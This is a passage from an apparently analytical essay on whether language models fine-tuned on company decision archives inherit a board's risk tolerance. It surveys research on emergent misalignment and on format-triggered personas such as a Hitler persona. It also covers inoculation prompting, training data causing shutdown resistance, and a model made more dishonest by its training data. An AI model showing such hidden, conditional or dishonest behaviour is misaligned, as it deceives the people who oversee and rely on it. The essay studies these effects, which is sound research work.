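The models could not have inferred these preferences from general knowledge, because Macbeth was as likely to want a dark condo as a bright one. As a check, the team asked untuned models how heavily they would weigh each attribute for the same agents. The untuned models' answers were almost uncorrelated with the weights the trained models had learned (0.10 and −0.01).

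This is good evidence that a model can learn an unwritten decision policy from only 50 decisions. Each model also distinguished 100 policies by the agent's name and the type of choice. A model trained on signed reviews might learn that one engineer is stricter than another, and its answer could depend on whose name is in the prompt. But Macbeth applied the same policy every time, and every case listed the same five attributes, whereas a compressor file may describe dozens of features and omit the one that decided the case.

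### The priorities of a firm

In *Aligning AI Decision-Making with Organizational Values*, Foster and Rawski study a setting closer to an institution. They used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, as the manager of simulated firms. In each scenario, they gave it two to five options for wages, prices or social spending, along with each option's value to shareholders, employees, customers and society. From 1,000 of the model's choices, they estimated how much weight it gave to each group.

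They did this for the untrained model and for the same model with a prompt describing the type of firm it worked for. They also trained three versions on 10,000 scenarios each, one for a profit-maximizing firm, one for a firm that weighs all four groups equally, and one for a nonprofit. The training method, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers and makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer in each pair.

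| Weight given to | Shareholders | Employees | Customers | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34% | 38% | 13% | 15% |
| **Profit firm:** target | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt only | 57% | 41% | 0% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned | 73% | 27% | 0% | 0% |
| **Balanced firm:** target | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Prompt only | 34% | 42% | 11% | 12% |
| Fine-tuned | 23% | 29% | 31% | 18% |
| **Nonprofit:** target | 0% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
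| Prompt only | 30% | 35% | 16% | 19% |
| Fine-tuned | 14% | 24% | 35% | 27% |

For both the profit firm and the nonprofit, fine-tuning moved the weight on shareholders 59 percent of the way from the untrained model's value to the target. The prompt alone moved it 35 percent of the way for the profit firm and 11 percent for the nonprofit. Even after training on 10,000 consistent decisions, the profit firm's model still gave more than a quarter of its weight to employees, whom the firm's rule ignored. Plunkett's high correlations are compatible with this partial shift, because a model that applied every weight at half strength would still correlate perfectly with the target.

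The preferred answers in Foster and Rawski's training data also argued for the chosen option, for instance by saying that it maximized profit, so the preference being taught was partly explicit. The data resembles an archive of decisions with well-written reasons more than one of terse approvals, and the model might have learned less from the choices alone.

In their presentation slides, Foster and Rawski describe an exploratory test of whether the training had changed anything else. They gave the models a standard 100-item personality questionnaire. The profit model's answers differed significantly from the untrained model's on 73 items, the nonprofit model's on 76 and the balanced model's on 24. The nonprofit model expressed much more willingness to flatter a boss for a raise and much more interest in living in an expensive neighborhood, which would be hard to predict from its training.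 Questionnaire answers may not predict conduct. But all three models had the same amount of training, so the gap between 24 and 76 suggests that the content of the training contributed to the changes.

### How narrow training can spread

The best-known cases of trained behavior spreading to other tasks involve obviously bad data. In another 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. A control model trained on secure answers to the same requests did not. Researchers call broad bad behavior after training on a narrow task *emergent misalignment*.

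*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight fields, including personal finance and car maintenance. Every data set caused more misalignment than the insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice. The difference is relevant to institutional records because a bad approval usually looks reasonable.

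Of these datasets, the risky financial advice data comes closest to reflecting a lax attitude to risk. According to *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), one version includes advice to put an emergency fund into volatile assets or borrow money to speculate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on such data raised its share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7 percent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 percent.

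The 40.7 percent comes from a kind of test in which another model grades answers to open-ended questions for how harmful or hostile they are. The test does not check whether the model would accept a higher chance of failure, so the figure does not measure risk tolerance. The advice is also bad for the customer by design, while many waivers are sound. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the type of data affects the type of misbehavior. Insecure code tends to produce models that seek control and violate privacy, and incorrect advice produces models that recommend harmful things. The paper also describes the reason misbehavior spreads so broadly as an open question.

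Harmless-looking data can also have strange effects. In late 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained on outdated names for birds started behaving as if it lived in the 19th century. In another experiment, they mixed 3,000 ordinary training examples with 90 that gave personal answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer. Those 90 all used a distinctive answer format. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) repeated this training on GPT-4.1 in *Conditional misalignment*. The model called itself Hitler in 31 percent of answers when the prompt asked for that format, and it behaved normally without the format.

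An archive also contains many small clues about who wrote it and when. A company's files from 1985 use that year's vocabulary, part numbers and regulations, and a model trained on them might also take on that decade's attitude to safety. No experiment has tested this. However, experiments with bird names and composers show that a model can infer a whole character from details that never mention it, even when those details make up only 3 percent of the training data.

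Such effects are hard to foresee. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used automated search to find 6,575 data sets that read like ordinary training material but cause one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown. In 63 percent of trials on a sample of 64 data sets, machine learning researchers correctly picked a behavior that the data caused, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. A leading language model was correct in 86 percent. The search looked specifically for surprising data, so the total does not show how often an ordinary data set has side effects. Most of the effects may also be modest, since a data set could qualify by raising a behavior detectably above its usual rate.

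At least one case arose in a commercial product. Ye and colleagues recount that Anthropic found that data meant to teach business skills had made its Claude Opus 4.7 model more dishonest, and used the finding to improve the training of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports that the model is markedly more honest when it works as an agent, although other changes between the two versions may have contributed. This is the closest published case to the trade in company archives, because Anthropic was trying to teach useful office work and also changed the model's character.

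### When the record marks a deviation as approved

A waiver differs from unrequested insecure code because someone with authority has considered the departure from the rule and allowed it. Experiments with insecure code suggest that this difference could matter. In one control data set, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. Models trained on this version did not become broadly misaligned. Their explanation was that a well-meaning assistant could have given these answers, so the model did not have to become malicious to produce them.

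*Inoculation prompting* turns this into a technique. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that requests the unwanted behavior, then leaves it out when people use the model. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model could produce the bad code by obeying the instruction, so training required less change to its behavior without the instruction. After training, the model rarely misbehaved when the instruction was absent.

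Tan's team could still bring the bad behavior back, though, with the prompt "You are evil", and to some degree just by telling the model that it writes insecure code. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for the Qwen2.5 models, where inoculation made a behavior less common by default but left it accessible.

Dubiński and colleagues found that even innocent prompts can trigger unwanted behavior. After inoculation with the "malicious, evil" instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when told to be "a direct, honest assistant", a prompt that had no such effect on the untuned model. They also inoculated a model against the Hitler persona with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The persona then appeared almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. Telling the models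 never to adopt unexpected characters also brought it back at substantial rates.

The same team went back to the educational data, the closest thing to a record of approved deviations. GPT-4.1 again showed almost no misalignment on the standard questions. When the researchers added a note about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned. A control model trained on secure code stayed near zero with and without the note. GPT-4o hardly showed the effect, at 0.3 percent.

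If waivers work in the same way, the words "approved by the board" might keep the model's everyday advice from becoming lax but leave it lax on prompts that look like waiver requests. The compressor company would use its model for exactly those prompts, so a general safety test could find no problems and still reveal very little about how the model reviews compressors.

The problem with this comparison is that the educational data and inoculation prompting train the model to act under permission, while the compressor archive trains it to give permission. In the first two, the permission is part of the prompt. In the archive, the case file is the prompt and the approval is the answer, so labeling more answers "approved" would not inoculate the model against approving too much. The developer would have to explain the leniency in the prompt, for example by asking the model to decide as a board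 that had become too lenient would.

That requires knowing that the board had become too lenient. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a second paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, acknowledge that the developer must know the unwanted behavior before training, which they list as a limitation. An institution's staff are, by definition, badly placed to describe its blind spots. Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that the protection weakens with longer training. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) adds that inoculation prompts often fail to produce the unwanted behavior in an untrained model, sometimes perhaps because the model refuses. Wichers and colleagues' earlier results link such failures to weaker protection.

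Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 had fewer problems after inoculation when it trained on answers it had written itself. With the exact inoculation prompt, 11.6 percent of its answers were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent after training on another model's answers, and other prompts no longer triggered the problem. Human engineers wrote the company's archive, so a model trained directly on it would be in the less favorable position of learning from answers it did not write.

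### What holds a learned attitude back

Developers train most commercial models to be helpful, honest and harmless before a company can fine-tune them, and this seems to make them cautious with money. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, measured the risk preferences of 50 models, then trained five of them on fewer than 200 examples of good and bad answers to questions about ethics and helpfulness.

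In one task, the model has $10 and can bet any part of it. It has a 67 percent chance of losing the bet and a 33 percent chance of winning two and a half times the amount. Each dollar bet earns 15.5 cents on average, so betting all $10 gives the highest average return. Mistral-7B, a small open model, bet $5.65 on average before the extra training and $1.05 afterwards. With $100 to bet, its average bet fell from $58.75 to nothing.

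Mistral's scores on a test of sentiment also fell sharply, so some of its caution could be general pessimism. The other four models showed similar overall shifts in risk-taking without much change in sentiment. Across all five, a 10 percent increase in ethics scores went with a 2 to 8 percent decrease in risk-taking.

Some of the trained models stayed cautious even when the researchers told them to love risk. Given that instruction, untuned Mistral bet $8.16 of its $10, while the fully trained version still bet nothing. However, a version trained only on harmlessness bet $9.00, more than the untuned model. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that safety training creates a lasting bias, but in this task that holds only for some versions.

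A safety-trained model may start out more cautious than the compressor company's board and resist becoming as lax. But the training examples on helpfulness and honesty changed the model's risk appetite without ever mentioning risk, so an attitude did spread to an unrelated task. The experiment also tested resistance to prompts, which are much weaker than further training. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o misaligned with 6,000 training examples, even though OpenAI had already given it extensive safety training.

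Mixing in ordinary data also limits the spread. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on equal parts bad advice and ordinary chat. Five showed negligible emergent misalignment. The exception, Qwen3-8B trained on risky financial advice, had a misalignment rate of 18 percent, give or take 8.

But dilution can hide a problem without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat. Less than 0.4 percent of its answers to standard questions were misaligned, even when 90 percent of the mixture was insecure code. When they asked for answers formatted as Python code, 22.3 percent were misaligned, though only 20 percent of the mixture was insecure code. In another experiment, one in five training recipes was a fish dish with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user who said they were bored on a road trip,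 but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Later training on good data helped more. After GPT-4o had learned from insecure code, training it on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat reduced its misalignment rate with the coding prompt to 0.41 percent. The untuned model's rate was zero, but a company might reasonably accept 0.41 percent in many uses. Good compressor reviews would be harder to collect in that quantity than chat examples, and chat examples may do less to correct a habit specific to compressors.

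A model can also learn an attitude on one subject without applying it to others. Bozoukov and colleagues isolated the internal change that made a model describe itself as risk-seeking and compared it with the change behind self-described insecure coding. The two were nearly unrelated. When they applied the change from one task to a model doing the other, only 10 to 22 percent of its answers matched the behavior. This suggests that a model doesn't have a single general setting for recklessness, at least when describing itself. However, risky bets and insecure code are very different subjects, and valves and brackets may be similar enough for a model to carry a habit from one to the other.

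### From clean data to a real archive

The experiments show that models can learn preferences from examples that only imply them. Results differ on how far those preferences spread, depending on the model, the mixture of data and the wording of the test. They can also vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions. With the same inoculated data and the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some of Dubiński's models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so 90 percent of the time.

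A real archive is much less consistent than the data in these experiments. In Plunkett's data, every choice followed from fixed weights, and in Foster and Rawski's, a formula determined the best answer. The Challenger records contain both warnings and waivers for the same joint, and a model trained on all of them could learn from either. Foster and Rawski acknowledge that their method assumes leaders can state their priorities beforehand, whereas in many organizations these emerge from argument.

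The lesson is also harder to isolate in an archive, because a thousand documents on one compressor might include two pages about the valve. Most of these experiments used neat pairs of questions and answers, and training on a company's raw text could have weaker or different effects. They also used models now well behind the leading ones, which may start with different attitudes to risk. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) finds that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash give up about 5 percent of a small gamble's average value to avoid the risk, and about 15 percent when $10 million is at stake. Two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, are nearly risk-neutral at every level of stakes.

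### A design for the missing experiment

Researchers could start with invented boards, because they would know each board's true risk tolerance. Let *r* be the expected loss divided by the benefit, and suppose a board approves when *r* is less than its multiplier *t*. A strict board with *t* = 1 and a lenient one with *t* = 5 agree on every case with *r* below 1 or above 5. For the twenty-first compressor, with a benefit of $200,000 and a possible loss of $20 million, they disagree only when the chance of failure is between 1 and 5 percent. A model cannot learn the difference between the boards from an archive without such cases, however large the archive is.

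The team would write two archives about the same cases, one for each board. The files would contain test results, arguments and decisions, but no statement of the rule. The team would train one copy of a model on each archive and another copy on the same files with the decisions shuffled among the cases. The shuffled files would keep the same paperwork and share of approvals, but a model could not learn the board's policy from them. Each version would need several training runs, given how much Dubiński's runs varied.

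Afterwards, all the models would review new cases that state *p*, *L* and *B*. The value of *r* at which a model switches from approving to refusing is an estimate of its own *t*. The share of the board's tolerance that it inherited is then

(log *t*_after − log *t*_before) / (log *t*_board − log *t*_before).

If the untrained model switches at 0.5 and the model trained on the lenient archive switches at 4, the share is log 8 / log 10, or about 90 percent. The shift counts as inheritance only if the model trained on the strict archive switches at a clearly lower value.

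The cases should cover compressors, other machines and everyday questions such as whether to skip a backup, at several levels of stakes. Only half of the prompts should look like the company's review forms, because a learned tolerance may not appear in other formats. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) offers a way to separate a model's estimate of danger from its choice of action, which would show whether training had changed the model's estimates or its tolerance. To test for blind spots, the team would include some files that mention a second valve and freezing weather without connecting them, and check whether training makes a model less likely to point out the hazard.

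The researchers could then make the archives more realistic one step at a time, by removing the refusals, letting the standard drift over the years, adding reviewers who disagree, or deleting the estimates of risk. If inheritance disappears at one of these steps, they will know which part of the record it depended on.

Researchers would study a real institution last. Its reviewers would privately write down the likelihood and severity of failure before each decision, perhaps for a year, so that the researchers could estimate the board's *t* and compare it with the model's. Writing down numbers might make the reviewers more careful, and the estimated *t* would then be that of a stricter board than the one that produced the older files.

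## What models supply when the reasons were never recorded

Reviewers can record their reasons from now on, but old files will still lack them. Many entries in a company archive resemble the compressor company's twentieth waiver, "known issue, accept as before". If someone asks a language model why the board approved that unit, the model will usually give a fluent answer. It may have drawn the reasons from other documents in the archive or from general engineering knowledge, or made them up. The source matters most if a developer adds such answers to the training data, because the next model then learns from them as if the board had written them.

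### How often models find the experts' reasons

*Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test so far. The researchers collected 100 software design problems, each with a decision and the reasons somebody had given for it. Half came from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and half from discussions on the code-hosting site GitHub. The researchers gave five models the problem and the decision, withheld the reasons, and asked for the design rationale. The models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) are now several generations old. All the cases were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized the answers.

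Each model worked in three ways: it answered a plain request, followed step-by-step instructions to list and then weigh advantages and disadvantages, and played all five agents in a team that searched the web and reviewed one another's analysis. *Recall* is the share of the experts' reasons that the model also gave, and *precision* is the share of the model's reasons that the experts had given.

| Average of five models | Plain request | Step by step | Team of agents |
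|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons per decision (experts: 1.98) | 4.55 | 5.77 | 5.31 |
| Recall | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Precision | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Correct, but not among the experts' reasons | 64% | 69% | 68% |
| Unclear | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.1% |
| Misleading | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

The models' precision was only 0.27 mainly because they gave more reasons than the experts did, not because most of their reasons were wrong. With the plain request, a model gave about 455 reasons for the 100 decisions, while the experts gave 198. Even if a model's 455 reasons had included all 198 of the experts', its precision would have been only 198/455, or 0.44. On average, 124 of the 455 reasons matched the experts', 295 were correct points that the experts had not made, 22 were unclear and 14 were misleading.

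The 295 correct points are good engineering arguments, but they may have had nothing to do with the decision. The researcher who rated them and the three colleagues who reviewed the ratings could judge whether an argument made sense, but not whether it had influenced anyone. Some experts may have had the same point in mind and found it too obvious to mention, and others may never have thought of it. This hardly matters to a programmer who wants to understand a system. It does matter to someone asking why a board accepted a slow valve, because a sound argument that played no part in the decision is a wrong answer to that question.

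The matches are also weaker evidence than they seem. On Stack Overflow, the person who recommends a solution usually isn't the one who adopts it, so the stated reasons may be the adviser's rather than the decision-maker's. And because every case came with stated reasons, we can learn little from the test about cases in which people preferred not to give any.

The reasons the models missed tended to depend on a project's circumstances. One team chose the Debian operating system partly because of the time it would take to move code over from other versions of Linux. The models' explanations typically left out such practical considerations, which, like a delivery date, can't be worked out from general knowledge.

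The models also tended to justify whatever decision they were given. With the plain request, only 16 percent of their explanations discussed any weakness. In one case, GPT-3.5 wrote that running parts of a program as separate processes would use the computer more efficiently, but left out the overhead of passing data between them. It included this overhead when prompted for disadvantages.

### Tools that search for recorded reasons

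Tests of newer models use different tasks, so they do not show how much better today's models would do on Zhou's problems. In *Can LLMs Extract Architectural Design Decisions from Source Code Commits?*, Karan, Dhar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro and three other models the code changes and commit messages behind 30 documented decisions and asked them to write down each decision. One researcher read all of Gemini's answers and found that many described what had changed but not why. For one change to the Cassandra database, Gemini listed several techniques for handling log files but did not mention that their purpose was speed.

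Gemini could probably have guessed that, so the gap may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for the decision. Adding examples of documented decisions made the answers shorter and raised their measured similarity to the originals, but the reasons were still missing. A developer who checks generated records with a similarity score could easily overlook that omission.

Other tools gather reasons from several documents. In *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026) first searched by hand for the reasons behind 63 code changes in five open-source projects. They read the commit messages, code comments, problem reports and review discussions, and found a stated goal for 61 changes, a stated need for only 34, an alternative for nine and a constraint for none. They left out reasons to do with timing because version-control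 data already contains the dates. But a date shows only when a programmer made a change, not whether a deadline was the reason for it.

Their tool, Argus, uses a language model to pick out sentences about goals, needs and alternatives, then summarizes them. On 50 of the changes, it found 93 percent of the sentences the researchers had marked, and 51 percent of the sentences it picked were among those marked. No extraction tool can find the need for the other 29 changes, because the documents do not contain it. Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis (2022), in *End-to-End Rationale Reconstruction*, acknowledge the same limit for their tool and warn that partial reasons could lead people to wrong decisions.

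Software can also check whether a record contains reasons. The tool in *CoMRAT* (Dhaouadi, Oakes and Famelis, 2025) labels the sentences of a commit message that give a decision or a reason, and shows a warning if fewer than half of them give reasons. In five parts of Linux, between 85 and 99 percent of commits had at least one such sentence. A company could use a tool like this to choose well-explained waivers for training, but the tool recognizes reasons by their phrasing, so it would accept an invented one.

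Meetings are a richer source than commits, because people say things there that they would not put in a formal record. *GADR* (Da Silva and Gama, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to turn transcripts of five software design meetings into decision records. The records covered about 18 of the 23 decisions that senior architects had identified. But the system sometimes recorded an idea as an accepted decision when people had only discussed it. In a meeting about a compressor, for example, it might record "we could probably ship it" as an accepted decision to ship.

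The system also looked up related records to add detail. One result included a requirement that an online game support 500 simultaneous connections and more than 5,000 daily users. Nobody had mentioned these figures, which came from another project's decision record. Participants still rated the records as clear and complete in 51 of 55 evaluations. Da Silva and Gama see some value in looking up a project's own earlier decisions, but even then the system could copy the monthly inspections from the first compressor waiver into the twentieth, although the board had stopped asking for them.

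### Storing reasons for coding agents

*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes saving the reasons with each code change instead of reconstructing them later. Programmers increasingly use AI agents to write code, and an agent often has the relevant considerations in its context when it finishes. The agent would add them to the commit message under fixed headings, including constraints, rejected alternatives, confidence, instructions for later programmers, and what it tested and did not test. Later agents would read these entries before changing the same code.

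The entry for the slow valve could list "wait for a faster valve (six weeks' delay)" under rejected alternatives and "freezing weather" under missing tests. Engineering records often omit both kinds of information. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, though, and Stetsenko concedes that people may approve poor entries without reading them. The instructions could also spread a deviation. If an early entry lists 0.7 seconds as acceptable, every later agent starts from that instruction.

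AI-written decision records are already common, according to the 22 practitioners and academics who met for *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026). Some described these records as a memory that agents keep between sessions. They also pointed out that AI does not know a team's skills or a company's constraints. Van Heesch and colleagues warn of "fly-by approval", in which people confirm an agent's requests as thoughtlessly as they dismiss cookie notices. An archive from 2026 may therefore contain generated reasons that a person approved with little thought.

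### Adding machine-written thoughts to training text

Some developers generate reasoning on purpose, to help models learn more from the same text. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) treat a document as the compressed result of a longer thought process. They had GPT-4o-mini write the background knowledge and intermediate steps behind passages of mathematical web text, then trained a small model on the passages and the thoughts together. It solved 25.4 percent of the problems on a competition mathematics test, compared with 5.7 percent for a model trained on the raw text.

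The thoughts can go before or after the original text. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts*, put them first, so the model learns to produce the reasoning and then the text. A 9-billion-weight model trained this way on US court documents scored 68.1 percent on a broad exam, compared with 66.7 percent when trained on the documents alone. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, put the thoughts last. They prompt a model to "simulate an expert's in-depth thought process" about a document, then append the result. An 8-billion-weight model trained this way solved 50 percent of grade-school math problems, compared with 19 percent without the added thoughts, although it had seen only about a third as many original documents.

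None of these studies compared the generated thoughts with what the original writers were thinking. For mathematics this hardly matters, since a valid proof is just as instructive if its author found it some other way. But it matters for approvals, because a board's real reason for approving one case determines which others it would approve.

A court example from Ishibashi and colleagues shows how a model can reason backwards from a conclusion. The original paragraph announces that the court will remove bidders' prices from its published decision. The model begins its generated thought with "I need to justify redacting information from the court decision", rejects one argument as too generic, and settles on the harm to the bidders' competitive position. The paragraph itself gives that reason, so the thought may be accurate here. But the model wrote it to support a conclusion it already had.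 If the record were only "accept as before", the model would have the conclusion and almost no recorded reasons to draw on.

Developers can also have a model replace parts of the text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a stronger model rewrites the continuation of an unsafe or poor passage but leaves the beginning unchanged, so the model in training learns to move from a bad start to a better continuation. Compared with ordinary training, the full method improved safety by 18.5 percent and factual accuracy by 36.2 percent in relative terms. In the accuracy check, however, the judging model is instructed to assume that the original human text is correct. If the board had written in a compressor archive that the valve was safe, such a judge might mark a correct warning as an error.

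### A waiver signed to meet a deadline

Suppose the board approved the twentieth compressor on a Thursday because the truck was coming on Friday. The file contains the valve's opening time and "known issue, accept as before". A developer asks a model to write the expert thinking that led to this entry, and it produces four sentences:

| Generated sentence | Source | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
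| "The board has accepted this valve before." | The archive | It is true but does not show that the valve is safe. |
| "Pressure vessels have a safety margin." | General knowledge | It is usually true, but the file does not give this vessel's margin. |
| "Monthly inspections will reveal any problems." | The first waiver | The board no longer asks for inspections. |
| "The reviewers therefore judged the risk to be low." | Invention | Nobody estimated the risk. They wanted to catch the truck. |

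Most engineers would find this explanation reasonable, and a rater like those in Zhou's study might mark several of its sentences correct. But it omits the delivery date, and its last sentence attributes to the board a belief it may never have held. If the board knew the risk was high and accepted it, the generated text misrepresents a high tolerance for risk as a low estimate of it. A model trained on many such texts might learn to underestimate how often slow valves fail, even if it would reject a unit when given the true probability.

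Filling in missing reasons can also destroy evidence. In the earlier example of 100 waivers, tests were the real reason for half and delivery dates for the other half, but 45 waivers cite tests and only five cite a date. The other 50 give no reason, and 45 of those were due to a delivery date, so a missing reason in this archive is strong evidence of a deadline.

A model that filled in the 50 missing reasons in the same proportions as the stated ones would attribute 45 waivers to tests and five to dates. If it assigned those reasons at random, it would get only nine of the 50 right. The completed archive would list tests as the reason for 90 waivers when the true number is 50, and nobody could tell which waivers had originally lacked a reason.

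### Correcting the record or excusing it

Generated reasons could nevertheless make the model safer than the board. Suppose the pressure in the vessel is 100 bar when the valve receives the signal to open, and rises by 10 bar a second until the valve opens. The vessel can withstand 108 bar. A valve that takes 0.7 seconds lets the pressure reach 107 bar, and one that takes 0.9 seconds lets it reach 109. If the generated reason for the old waivers is that the pressure stays below the limit, a model that learns this reason should refuse the 0.9-second valve. The generated reason is a better rule than the board's own, even though it is not why the board granted the waivers, since the board was thinking about the truck.

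If the generated reason is that earlier units had no accidents, the model will probably approve the 0.9-second valve too, and will now give a reason for doing so. A reviewer who reads "accept as before" can see that the explanation is missing and may ask for one, but is less likely to question a paragraph about margins and inspections.

The low share of misleading arguments in Zhou's results and the safety gains from rewriting both support the hopeful view. But the models in Zhou's study were explaining mostly reasonable software choices, for which sound arguments exist. A model asked for the rationale behind a bad decision has to find the best case for it. Rewriting, which improved safety, could change the text, whereas methods that only add thoughts leave the original conclusion in place. If an archive contains many accepted deviations, a model therefore seems likely to justify them unless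 the developer changes the task.

The developer could ask the model whether the file supports the decision before asking why the board made it, and allow "the reason is not recorded" as an answer. The model would also need the measurements and delivery dates. The developer should also ask for disadvantages, since this reduced misleading arguments in Zhou's study. Labeling the generated text would let a later developer remove it. These steps would help a model review valves more sensibly, but it would imitate the board less faithfully.

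No published experiment seems to have added generated reasoning to an institution's decisions and measured the effect on a model's risk tolerance. Researchers could do this with an invented board that approves slow valves only when a delivery is due. They would remove the board's reasons, then train one model on the bare files and another on the same files with generated explanations. The first model might learn to approve slow valves mainly before deliveries. If the second approved them at any time, the explanations would have turned the board's habit of giving in to deadlines into a general rule that slow valves are safe.

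## Evidence from real institutional decisions

Institutions were copying their past decisions into software long before they had language models. These cases use real records, which reflect preferences people actually held, but nobody knows those preferences exactly or controlled the conditions. The oldest clear case is a medical school's admissions software from the 1970s.

### An admissions program that copied its selectors

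Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote the program to screen applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school received about 2,500 applications a year and rejected three quarters of them on paper. About 70 percent of the applicants who passed this stage received an offer, so the first screening decided the outcome for most applicants. Franglen, who was one of the selectors, studied how he and his colleagues chose, then wrote rules to reproduce their choices, hoping to save time and treat applicants more consistently.

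In the British Medical Journal editorial *A blot on the profession* (reproduced in full in the AI Incident Database), Lowry and Macpherson (1988) report that Franglen adjusted the program until it had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings in 1979. IEEE Spectrum describes the same figure as the share of cases on which the program and the panel agreed. These measures differ, because a program's gradings could correlate highly with the panel's even if it graded everyone more harshly. By 1982, the program was doing all the initial screening.

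The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Higher scores were worse, and the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school, found that a non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score and that being a woman added three on average. Collier, one of the two lecturers who reported the program, describes in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) how he asked an administrator to enter the same applicant twice. The applicant scored 19 as a white man, which would have led to an interview, and 37 as a non-white woman, which meant a rejection. The 18-point difference equals the sum of the two penalties the Commission found.

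In 1988, the Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination in its admissions. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reproduced the selectors' existing bias.

The case shows that a preference can pass from past decisions into software even when the software is meant to make decisions fairer. But Franglen wrote the rules by hand, and as a selector he may have relied partly on his own idea of how his colleagues chose. Nobody seems to have measured whether the program discriminated more or less than the panel had.

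The school could not have detected the discrimination from the agreement rate that persuaded it to trust the program. If Franglen had removed both penalties and kept the number of interviews the same, about 60 of the 2,000 applicants would have gained an interview and 60 others would have lost one, changing 6 percent of the decisions. The fairer program could still have agreed with the panel about 90 percent of the time, which is similar to the original program's rate.

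Comparing St George's with rival medical schools would not have revealed the unfairness either, because a school can treat applicants unfairly and still have a better record than its rivals. Lowry and Macpherson note that 12 percent of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School.

People inside the school had noticed the rules. According to IEEE Spectrum, an internal review questioned the weight given to names and birthplaces, and Franglen answered that the rules came from earlier admissions data and would have only a marginal effect. Collier recounts that an administrator raised concerns in 1984 and that his manager told him to keep them confidential. A compressor company could similarly defend its model by saying that it approves what the board always approved, but that would show only that the model copies the board accurately.

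The Commission had unusually good evidence because the penalties were explicit numbers in a program. An investigator has to estimate such a penalty from a language model's decisions, because the model has no line of code that deducts 15 points.

### How the lens model compares two decision-makers

Psychologists have made such estimates for human experts since the 1950s and 1960s, using a method based on Egon Brunswik's *lens model*. It describes a judgment *J* as a weighted sum of the features of a case, which psychologists call cues:

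*J* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*C*₁ + *β*₂*C*₂ + …

Each *C* is the value of a cue and each *β* is the weight the decision-maker gives it. Researchers collect many decisions, use regression to find the weights that best reproduce them, and do the same for a second decision-maker who saw the same cues. They can then compare the two sets of weights using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 if the sets are proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are exactly opposed.

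Suppose a regression on the compressor board's decisions gives a weight of −2 for a slow valve, 1 for a passed bench test and 2 for a close delivery date. A model's weights for the same cues are −2, 2 and 1. The similarity is the sum of the products divided by the lengths of the two lists:

[(−2)(−2) + (1)(2) + (2)(1)] / (3 × 3) = 8/9 ≈ 0.89.

That score is high, although the model gives the test twice as much weight as the board does and the delivery date half as much.

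The method has a serious gap when the question is risk tolerance. A board with the rule *p* × *L* < *t* × *B* approves a unit when

log *t* − log *p* − log *L* + log *B* > 0.

In this form, the weights on the probability of failure, the loss and the benefit are −1, −1 and 1 for every board, whatever its tolerance. The tolerance appears only in the constant, *β*₀ = log *t*, which a comparison of cue weights leaves out. A strict board with *t* = 0.1 and a lax one with *t* = 5 would therefore have a cosine similarity of exactly 1. Cosine similarity measures whether two decision-makers pay attention to the same things. Researchers also have to compare how often they approve the same cases to find out whether they accept the same amount of risk.

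### Ten models and the European Court of Human Rights

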